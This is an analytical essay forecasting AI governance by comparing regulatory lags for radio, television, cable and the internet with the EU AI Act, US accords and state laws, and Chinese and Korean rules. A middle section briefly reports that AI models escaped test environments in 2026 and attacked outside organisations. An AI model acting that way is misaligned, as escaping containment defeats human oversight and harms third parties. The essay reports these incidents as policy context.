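Only the permit system separates the two shorter lags, radio and television, from the two longer ones, and this match could be chance. A yes-or-no trait assigned by coin toss would match all four cases one time in 16, and with five such traits, the chance that at least one matches is about 28% (1 − (15/16)⁵). The real traits also overlap. Television had both an inherited regulator and a permit system because of the 1927 Act, so we cannot tell from its zero lag which one mattered.

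Comparisons within one medium are more useful than comparisons between media, because they hold most other things constant. The contrasts between microwave and wire in cable television, and between domain names and posts on the internet, both support the idea that governance came earlier where operators needed a permit. No comparison this good isolates the effect of industry support or of disasters.

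### Which causes hold for AI

Governments can control AI's physical stage but mostly not its digital one. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), by the former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler, describes the industry as layers, with chips at the bottom, followed by cloud computing, models and applications. A few companies dominate the lower layers, and the equipment is expensive and hard to hide. A rule requiring permission to buy or use very large numbers of chips could work rather like a broadcasting licence if officials had the legal power to refuse.

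A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone can copy weights that a developer has published. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares this with encryption, the software that scrambles messages. For about two decades the United States classed strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Determined foreign users got it anyway, and the restrictions led manufacturers to build in weaker "export-grade" versions, which left security flaws that lasted for decades. Vermeer warns against any policy that depends heavily on controlling software or weights, and adds that hardware controls could also fail if ordinary computers become good enough to create dangerous models. Rules on training the largest models might therefore come quickly, while rules on models already in circulation might take much longer.

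AI companies have asked for regulation, as the broadcasters did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. But support in principle has been a poor guide to behaviour. According to Vermeer, many people who signed a 2023 call for a pause in AI development promptly ignored it. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to shield AI developers from state laws. A national AI law that did this would resemble the federal spam law, which overrode stricter state rules. It would shorten the lag to a first rule but might delay working governance.

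Older laws already cover a lot of what people do with AI. Brookings quotes Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying "There is no AI exception to the laws on the books". Laws against fraud and discrimination still apply when software carries out the act. Product law may apply too. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, partly on the theory that its app was a defective product. None of this lets an agency inspect a model or block it before release, so older law will probably govern individual injuries much sooner than large-scale risks.

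Free-speech law could delay some AI rules for decades without affecting others. Vermeer reports that First Amendment cases helped end the encryption controls, and he expects similar trouble for governments that try to restrict openly published models. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election material. The Florida judge, however, declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Rules on what models may say, or on publishing weights, seem most likely to be struck down, as in *Reno*. Rules on chips, data centres and security are safer because they concern equipment and conduct.

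Of the causes of early or late governance, a disaster is the only one forecasters can't know in advance. If one happens, the precedents suggest that lawmakers will quickly pass a law shaped by that event, and that law may not suit the next use of the technology.

### How other researchers choose their cases

Researchers who want lessons for AI have picked very different comparisons. The most systematic attempt comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, scored American federal agencies on five variables:

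- how many binding words, such as "shall" and "must", their rules contain
- the share of their staff with doctorates
- their fines against very large companies since 2000
- how often their rules mention assessing risk
- how often their rules mention assessing uncertainty

They dropped a sixth variable, attention to unlikely catastrophes, because they could not measure it validly. They then selected regulators in the top 5%. The Environmental Protection Agency scored almost twice as high as the Federal Reserve, which came next. The list also includes the FCC, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the offices responsible for railroad safety and commercial rocket launches. Counting words is a crude method, and rules on hemp farming and train horns also scored near the top.

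Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted models for designing a regulator, so it made sense to look for strong ones. Their list would be a misleading guide to timing, though, because it leaves out every open case.

Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering because influential people already cite them as models for AI and because they differ from one another. He compares their risks, military uses and entry costs, and whether governments can control physical assets. He thinks the nuclear model may suit AI if it turns out to be dangerous, expensive and dependent on trackable equipment. He thinks the internet model may suit AI if the risks are small, and the genetic engineering model if AI is dangerous and cheap.

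Vermeer's internet case is mostly about technical standards, which engineers had been writing together since the 1970s. The internet therefore had technical governance before it opened to commercial use, but the governance of its platforms is still unsettled. His encryption case also complicates the measure, because export rules applied from the start and lasted about 20 years. By the usual milestones, exports reached a lasting settlement with almost no lag, but Vermeer treats the policy as a failure.

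Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* adds one case of early governance and one of late governance. After learning to combine DNA from different organisms, biologists paused some experiments and met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to propose safeguards. Federal guidelines for publicly funded laboratories followed in June 1976. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted a stricter ordinance in February 1977, after a citizens' board met twice a week through the previous autumn. The polygraph, or lie detector, had no such process. Judges kept it out of many trials, but by 1983 Americans were taking more than a million tests a year for hiring. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using it.

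Writing for Brookings, Wheeler uses the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent for governing AI. He argues that lawmakers can't predict how a technology will develop and should regulate the behaviour of the companies that control its bottlenecks. He wants lawmakers to require fair access to computing power and models first, then add safety audits and other protections. He considers the second step impossible without the first, because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. But a law could give inspectors access without giving it to competitors, so safety rules need not wait for fair access.

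The 1996 Act also gives only mixed support for Wheeler's approach. The FCC carried out more than 100 rule-makings and other actions under it, and by his own account large companies still won. The FCC also lost its broadband rules because of the Act's service categories. The lag in governing internet access under the Act is either zero or at least 30 years, depending on whether one counts access by telephone or by broadband.

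For some of the cases these researchers chose, the next table shows the lag between first commercial service and the first law written for the technology, rounded to whole years. For the polygraph, the lag is counted from first practical use.

| Technology | Chosen by | Clock starts | First law written for it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock trading | Anderson-Samways and colleagues | 1792: New York brokers' agreement | 1933: Securities Act | 141 |
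| Polygraph | Issues in Science and Technology | 1921: police use in a theft case | 1988: federal limits on employers | 67 |
| Internet | Vermeer | 1995: commercial opening | 1996: Communications Decency Act | 1 |
| Commercial rocket launches | Anderson-Samways and colleagues | 1989: first licensed launch | 1984: Commercial Space Launch Act | −4 |
| Recombinant DNA | Vermeer; Issues in Science and Technology | 1982: first approved medicine | 1977: Cambridge ordinance | −6 |
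| Nuclear power | Vermeer; Anderson-Samways and colleagues | 1957: power to the commercial grid | 1946: Atomic Energy Act | −11 |

A forecaster could defend almost any number by choosing different cases from this table. But in all three cases with negative lags, developers relied on the government for nuclear material, launch sites or research money before anyone had a product to sell. The leading AI companies mostly pay for their own research and equipment, which gives officials less chance to set conditions early.

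## Where AI governance stands on the same scale

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022. By early December 2026, the European Union could fine the companies that build such models, the United States was relying mainly on voluntary promises and state laws, and China had been vetting chatbots for more than three years. The three score very differently on the tests applied to radio, television, cable and the internet.

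### Starting the clock

ChatGPT is the best match for the first commercial services used as the starting point for the other media. It was free at first, but so were KDKA's broadcasts, and OpenAI began charging $20 a month for a better version in February 2023. Companies had already sold AI for decades in software that read handwriting, recommended films or scored loan applicants, but ChatGPT let ordinary people use a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, by typing to it.

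| Start | Years to the first EU bans (February 2025) | Years to the Commission's powers over models (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple releases the voice assistant Siri on the iPhone (October 2011) | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| OpenAI announces a commercial service for developers, using its GPT-3 model (June 2020) | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| ChatGPT opens to the public (November 2022) | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| OpenAI begins charging for ChatGPT (February 2023) | 2.0 | 3.5 |

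GPT-3 is the strongest alternative starting point for measuring the lag. It was a general-purpose model offered commercially, and counting from it would give Europe a lag of 6.1 years, almost the same as the 6.3 years before regulators had secure authority over American radio. But its customers were software developers, and most people used it only through other companies' products. Siri is a poor starting point for rules about general-purpose models because it could do only a short list of tasks.

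An earlier starting date would be fairer for some other rules. Software that ranks job applicants was on sale long before 2022, so counting from ChatGPT's release understates how long hiring software went without its own rules.

### Europe's law and its stages

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. Legislators agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on August 1, 2024, according to the Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024). Its duties start in stages, and the dates below come from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, including the changes lawmakers made in July 2026.

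| Date | What starts to apply | Years after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on some uses, such as social scoring | 2.2 |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2.7 |
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; most transparency rules | 3.7 |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | 4.0 |
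| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 5.0 |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products | 5.7 |

The EU therefore had its first rule written for AI after 2.2 years. Secure authority is best dated to August 2026, because the Commission could not punish developers that ignored their duties during the year before. It can now demand information, test a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

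The duties for high-risk systems, by contrast, were postponed. They cover AI used in areas such as hiring, education, policing, migration and access to essential services. Stand-alone systems were due to come under these duties on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and delayed them by sixteen months. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that many of the technical standards companies would have to follow are still being written.

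The 2021 proposal was mostly about these high-risk uses, and legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Commission is now enforcing that chapter, while the high-risk rules will start to apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. The EU postponed them deliberately, so the delay is weak evidence of how fast it can act. People whom high-risk systems assess for jobs or benefits still have to wait for these rules, though older laws on discrimination and personal data protect them in the meantime.

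The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, shows how little can change when a law takes effect. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban began, according to research that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One afternoon is too short to judge any law, but spam law also struggled with offenders who were hard to find. The Commission has sent information requests to Apple, Google and Meta, which are much easier to find than the people running the sites.

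### The first test of the Commission's powers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission did not gain the power to fine model developers until days later.

On August 26 the Commission took its first regulatory step under the Act, sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews).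 By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both, which could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

An information request falls short of working governance. Liu's measure for embodied AI ends at a formal review, so opening the investigations would complete an institutional response about half a year after the incidents. Under the tests for the four media, the response would not be complete until a company had to obey an order or pay a fine. The Commission's case against X under the Digital Services Act took almost two years to reach that point.

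Lawyers also question whether the Commission can act on the incidents under the AI Act, because the Act exempts research and both took place during tests. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If a company challenges that reading, the Commission's position will resemble the FCC's before the Supreme Court upheld its authority over cable television in 1968. The Commission would still have secure authority over models on sale from August 2026, but its authority over models in the laboratory, where the most capable ones appear first, would not be secure until a court ruled in its favour.

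The Commission would probably object to a test that counts only orders and fines. It describes technical talks with developers as "a first tool of choice" and has held them since 2025 (European Commission). Most of the large developers signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply, although Meta refused and X signed only the chapter on safety and security. These talks may well change what companies do, but outsiders can't see whether they have. Hoover's informal system for radio worked only until Zenith refused to follow it.

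Staffing is a problem too. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 people, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more. A Pour Demain report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The AI Office has still had a much better start than the Federal Radio Commission had in late 1927.

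Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Four of those months have passed without a formal case. Opening one is politically risky, since President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law.

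### What Europe's older laws already covered

Europe's first forceful action against ChatGPT came four months after its launch, at the end of March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The authority relied on the EU's data protection regulation, which had applied since 2018. If the misuse of personal data were the main problem with AI, Europe's lag to working governance would be about 0.3 years.

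The Digital Services Act entered into force two weeks before ChatGPT launched, but the European Commission took 3.8 years to apply it to the service. On August 31, 2026, it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the act. OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to minors, elections and users' mental well-being by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Part of the delay was a wait for ChatGPT to reach the act's threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI first reported a figure above it in October 2025, ten months before the designation.

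ChatGPT's designation rests on its search function, because the law defines a search engine partly by its ability to search all websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that most people know ChatGPT as a chat window that does not necessarily search the web. They think the chat function might still fall under the risk assessment as a "related system", but nobody has settled this. The FCC had similarly partial control of cable through the microwave links that cable systems used.

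In January 2026 the Commission also used the same law to open a formal investigation of X over its chatbot Grok, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)).

### American promises and state laws

American agencies have also extended old law to cover AI. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice. On February 8, the FCC ruled that a 1991 statute on automated calls covers voices made with AI. The FCC had spent a decade denying that it had power over cable, but it claimed this power within a few weeks. The statute made that much easier because it already mentioned "artificial" voices.

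The federal government has had much less success with the models themselves. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule requiring regular reports. The closest thing to a federal statute on AI is the Take It Down Act of May 2025. Counting it puts the first US rule at 2.5 years, but it covers only intimate images.

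The main federal measure is now the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Six companies signed the accord on September 29, 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which also build models, are not among the six.

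The accord had no dates at first, but the White House published some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, and the companies set their own standards.

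The accord meets none of the four milestones because it is not binding. It could still matter if it gains legal force, which the White House was considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The Federal Trade Commission might also treat a broken public promise as deception, as it did with GeoCities in 1998, but that would only hold companies to what they had promised.

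States have gone further. Utah has required some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI since May 2024, 1.4 years after ChatGPT's release. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI the same month but postponed it before it took effect. California's governor signed a law on the most advanced models exactly a year before the White House accord, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027.

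California's attorney general has clear statutory power over these developers, so secure authority there arguably dates to January 2026, a lag of 3.1 years. But the power is over disclosure, and a company that publishes a weak safety plan and follows it has complied, so even strict enforcement would not govern what the models do. The state law also faces federal opposition. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision 99 to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not cancel those laws, so they stand unless a judge or Congress removes them.

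Congress could replace this arrangement, but the November 2026 elections split control of the government. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, while Trump keeps his veto. A bill to override the states would then need the support of a Democratic Congress, and Trump could veto a strict federal safety law. Radio bills also stalled in Congress for years, until the Zenith ruling pushed it to act.

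### China and South Korea

China had binding rules on generative AI three years before the main enforcement date of the AI Act, which Reuters described as the world's first legislation to regulate the technology (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Chinese agencies issued these rules as regulations, so they were not laws passed by the legislature. The rules on "deep synthesis" (text, images, voices and video made by algorithms) took effect on January 10, 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT launched. Broader measures on generative AI services followed on August 15.

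Under the August measures, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to everyone on August 31, 2023, after it got approval. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, so the fairest start date there is probably Baidu's opening, which makes China's lag to working governance zero. The lag is zero because the regulator decided when public service could begin, as the American regulator did with television in 1941.

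China's 2023 measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that threatens state power. They do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so they would not cover an accident during an internal test, like the one at Hugging Face. China reached working governance of political content at once, but the measures settle little about loss of control.

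South Korea's National Assembly passed a framework act on AI in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires companies to tell users about generative AI and sets safety duties for the largest models and for "high-impact" uses such as healthcare and hiring. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea has a first rule, and arguably secure authority, at 3.1 years, but it does not yet have working governance because it has put off enforcement. South Korea too acted sooner under an older law. In February 2025 its privacy regulator had new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek suspended for about two months.

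### The scorecard in December 2026

The lags below are in years from November 30, 2022. The first column counts only rules made with AI in mind, because general laws on privacy, fraud and copyright applied to AI before ChatGPT existed.

| Jurisdiction | First rule made for AI | Secure authority | Working governance | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | February 2025: first bans (2.2) | August 2026: powers over models (3.7) | **Open**, at least 4.0 | Whether the Act covers internal testing; Italy's action of March 2023 (0.3), if personal data is the main issue |
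| United States, federal | May 2025: Take It Down Act (2.5) | **Open**, at least 4.0 | **Open**, at least 4.0 | October 2023 reporting order (0.9), since revoked |
| California | January 2026: law on advanced models (3.1) | January 2026 (3.1), over disclosure | **Open**, at least 4.0 | Whether federal challenges to state laws succeed |
| China | January 2023: deep synthesis rules (0.1) | August 2023 (0.7) | August 2023 (0.7) | Zero, if counted from Baidu's opening; open, if the main issue is loss of control |
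| South Korea | January 2026: framework act (3.1) | January 2026 (3.1) | **Open**, at least 4.0 | Whether authority counts while fines are suspended |

No jurisdiction can have a confirmed lasting settlement yet. The earliest possible date is August 2033, for China.

### Unusually fast, or early on paper

The strongest case that AI governance is arriving fast comes from comparing it with earlier media at the same age. In November 1924, four years after KDKA began broadcasting, Hoover was allocating radio frequencies under a law that did not let him refuse a licence. Cable television in 1952 had town permits but no federal rules on its programmes or prices. By April 1999, the internet had new laws on copyright and children's data, but the Supreme Court had struck down the main law on harmful content. Only television's governance was further along than Europe's governance of AI is now. Europe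 took more than 28 years from the internet's commercial opening to bring the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, and 3.7 years to get comparable powers over AI models.

Comparing technologies at the same age also avoids judging AI governance too early. Radio took eight years to get working governance, so it had none after four. AI's lag of four years so far is therefore not yet evidence that its governance is slow.

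The counterargument is that AI governance is already later than radio's or cable's, measured by how many people were using the technology. Radio had reached about 27% of American homes, and cable under 5%, when their working governance began. AI's working governance has not begun outside China, yet OpenAI reports 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, a little over a third of the population, and Vermeulen and Lemoine call that only a slice of ChatGPT's users. The comparison is rough because monthly users and homes are different units.

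The models have also changed since the rules were written. European legislators settled the chapter on general-purpose models in 2023, when the product most people knew was a chatbot. By the summer of 2026, the Commission's first hard case was about agents that broke into other companies' systems. On paper, the Act covers this risk by requiring developers of the most advanced models to address loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. So in Europe, the complaint that the law misses the main risks is mostly wrong, apart from the doubt about testing. The complaint about enforcement is fair but only four months old.

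Both complaints hold in the United States. Most of the leading developers are American, and the federal government has no secure authority over their models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". European regulators can reach these companies only through what they sell in Europe, so the most advanced model a company keeps for its own use is the hardest for any regulator to govern.

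## Turning the record into a forecast for AI

The question to forecast is whether the US federal government will have working governance of general-purpose AI models by December 5, 2031. By the tests applied to the four media, governance is working when a federal body has secure legal power over the models, binding rules cover what most people use them for, and a major developer has had to obey at least one penalty or order.

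Several close cases do not count: voluntary commitments such as the White House accord, Federal Trade Commission cases over broken promises, laws on one kind of output such as the Take It Down Act, laws that only require developers to publish safety plans, and enforcement by a state such as California. The answer is also no if a developer is still contesting an unclear statute in court on the closing date.

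### The record as a base rate

In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster finds out how similar past cases turned out before considering the details of the new one. A city predicting when its tram line will open would first look up how long other cities' lines took, then read its own construction schedule. The method draws on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people planning a project concentrate on its details and neglect the record of similar projects.

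Of the four media in the reference class, radio, television and cable reached working governance after 8, 0 and 20 years, and internet platforms still lack it after 31.6. The three finished cases average 9.3 years, but that average leaves out the longest wait. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, includes the unfinished case. Governance arrived three times in a combined 59.6 years (8 + 0 + 20 + 31.6), which gives a rate of about 5% a year, or a mean lag of 19.9 years.

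If the chance of governance is the same every year, the probability that it arrives within *t* years is 1 − exp(−*t*/19.9). That gives a 22% chance within five years and 40% within ten, and the chance reaches 50% in 2040.

Three events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. A standard method gives a 95% range for the true yearly rate of about a fifth of the estimate to 2.4 times it, which puts the five-year chance between 5% and 45%. A more cautious method, often used when the count stops at a calendar date, raises the upper end of that chance to 52%. Both ranges account only for random variation, not for choosing the wrong cases or dating them wrongly, so the next table changes those choices one at a time.

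| What changes | Events | Years of waiting | Mean lag in years | Chance within five years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: four media, working governance | 3 | 59.6 | 19.9 | 22% | 5–45% |
| Secure authority is the milestone | 3 | 57.9 | 19.3 | 23% | 5–46% |
| Cable left out | 2 | 39.6 | 19.8 | 22% | 3–51% |
| Television left out | 2 | 59.6 | 29.8 | 15% | 2–37% |
| Cable and television left out | 1 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 12% | 0–37% |
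| Internet left out | 3 | 28.0 | 9.3 | 41% | 10–72% |
| Section 230 counts as governing the internet | 4 | 28.8 | 7.2 | 50% | 17–78% |
| Seven American internet questions counted separately | 7 | 142.9 | 20.4 | 22% | 9–37% |

Changing the milestone to secure authority makes almost no difference (television's negative lag counts as zero). Leaving out cable changes nothing either, because its lag is close to the mean. Without television, the chance falls to 15%, because television contributes an event but no waiting time. Leaving out the internet has the largest effect, as it did in the trend test.

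In the last row, using seven internet questions instead of one gives the same 22%, with a narrower range. The agreement is partly luck, and the range is too narrow because the seven questions are not independent evidence. They share a Congress, a constitution and often the same companies.

### Why the yearly chance is probably not constant

Television fits the formula badly. The formula's constant yearly chance makes a lag of exactly zero almost impossible, but television's lag was zero because the FCC kept sponsored broadcasts off the air until its rules were ready. That can't happen with AI in the United States, where ChatGPT has been sold for years.

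Since AI is now four years old, the forecast can count only the years after each medium reached that age. This excludes television, which the FCC governed from the start. The other three media waited a combined 47.6 years after age four, and two of them reached working governance. At a constant yearly rate, that gives AI a 19% chance of reaching it in the next five years. A second method drops the doubtful assumption of a constant rate and counts how many of the three reached working governance between their fourth and ninth years. Only radio did, which gives 33%, but the 95% range for one success in three tries runs from 1% to 91%, too wide to be of much use.

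The yearly chance of working governance may also fall as a technology ages, because the easy cases are governed early and the hard ones remain. Internet platforms account for more than half of the total waiting time in the record. An estimate of 5% a year is too high if AI resembles them and too low if it resembles radio. Neither radio nor the internet had working governance at year four, so AI's lag so far can't show which one it resembles.

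Governance also tends to come in bursts, as it did after the Titanic sank and after the Zenith ruling, and its steps tend to follow a fixed order. A regulator can't fine anyone until a legislature has given it the power and it has staff. The formula gives next month the same chance as any month in 2031, although there is no federal statute to enforce next month.

### Adjusting for what is known about AI

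All the adjustments below change the yearly rate except the last, which shortens the window. Evidence supports the direction of each adjustment, but the sizes are judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different sizes.

**Demand for a law doubles the forecast rate.** Members of both parties have written bills on the most advanced models. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment. OpenAI, the largest developer, also wants a law. It published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, 2026, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In September it emailed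 congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Doubling seems enough. Radio broadcasters also spent years asking for a law while the bills failed. Dickinson cites a tracker that listed over 150 AI bills in the 2023–2024 Congress, none of which gave anyone power over general-purpose models.

**Obstacles lower the rate by 30%.** The main dispute is whether a federal law should override state laws, and it gets harder to settle as states pass more of them. The Washington lobbyist Bruce Mehlman, in his newsletter *Six-Chart Sunday*, counts 1,561 AI bills introduced in the states in part of one year, and adds that responsibility for AI in Congress is split among many committees. California has since enacted two more safety laws, one of which has a state agency designate independent organisations to assess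 new frontier models. President Trump can veto a strict bill until January 2029, and judges now interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies.

**The risk of accidents justifies raising the rate by half.** Disasters produced some of the quickest laws in the record. AI models escaped their test environments and attacked outside companies in the summer of 2026, so a worse accident before 2031 is easy to imagine. The increase is modest because those incidents led to a voluntary accord but no federal statute in the next five months.

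**Allowing time for enforcement takes 1.7 years off the window.** That is how long radio took to get from the 1927 Act to the general reallocation of stations. The figure is optimistic, because Europe took just over three years from adopting the Digital Services Act to its first fine, and nearly eight years passed between the children's privacy Act and the Xanga penalty. The historical rate already includes some of this delay, so the subtraction may count part of it twice.

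| Step | Yearly rate | Years that count | Chance of working governance by December 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the four media | 5.0% | 5 | 22% |
| Demand for a law (× 2) | 10.1% | 5 | 40% |
| Obstacles (× 0.7) | 7.0% | 5 | 30% |
| Accidents (× 1.5) | 10.6% | 5 | 41% |
| Time to enforce | 10.6% | 3.3 | 29% |

The adjusted estimate of 29% is close to the initial 22% and well within the range that chance alone could produce. It depends most on the first adjustment, for political demand. The estimate would be 16% if political demand made no difference and 41% if it tripled the rate.

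### What forecasting sites have asked

No forecasting site seems to have a question about working governance. The closest ones are about statutes and executive orders, and most of them close at the end of 2026.

The forecast with the closest time span is on Metaculus, a site where volunteers submit probabilities and build up a track record. Its users were asked whether the United States will adopt a "law, regulation, or executive order mandating safety checks for AI models" before January 20, 2029. The community forecast was 35% in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), and 25% at the start of November, as shown beside Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025). The adjusted rate above gives a 20% chance of a statute by the same date. That is fairly close to the November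 figure, but Metaculus counts executive orders, which are much easier to get than statutes. Its forecasts also predate the models' escapes and the 2026 elections.

In late July, 820 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance for 2026 at 21%. To count, a statute or order must impose "at least one new AI safety requirement" on a private company that develops or deploys models, according to Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet with play money. Bettors there put the chance at 26% in early May.

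The real-money version is Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027*, which leaves out executive orders. The president must sign a bill by December 31, 2026, that does at least one of four things:

- forbids the creation or release of specific AI systems
- limits how developers train them
- bars them from certain uses
- requires human oversight of their operation

A narrow law that kept chatbots out of one kind of customer service could satisfy the third item without affecting general-purpose models. The price was 28% in mid-May 2026. By early June it was 9%, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027*, a page that collects prices from betting sites. The price deserves little weight because it moved 19 points while total trading since the market opened grew only from $98,173 to about $99,000.

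The only odds that reach as far as 2031 are much higher, but they are also the least reliable. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* covers laws requiring some form of safety evaluation or licensing that could in principle stop a model from being trained or deployed. It gives 71% for before 2031, 66% for before 2030 and 69% for before 2029. The last two can't both be right, because any law in force before 2029 would also be in force before 2030. In a busy market, someone would have made money by correcting this.

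Narrower AI laws get better odds on the prediction site Manifold. In February 2026, *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* gave a 71% chance to limits on deepfakes of real people and a 26% chance to limits on models above a certain size, both before January 3, 2027. A month later, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027* gave a 24% chance to a law overriding state rules.

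One published forecast has already come true. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates AI before January 1, 2026?*, the crowd's final forecast was 1%, and no such law passed. Both houses of Congress had already passed the Take It Down Act when RAND published the question, but RAND explained in the background note that the Act did not directly regulate AI systems. Under a looser definition that counted the Act, the same crowd would have had to forecast nearly 100%.

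Mehlman considers AI regulation a matter of "when, not if", which is compatible with almost any of the probabilities here. Even a constant 5% chance each year makes governance certain eventually, but it leaves a 78% chance of none by 2031.

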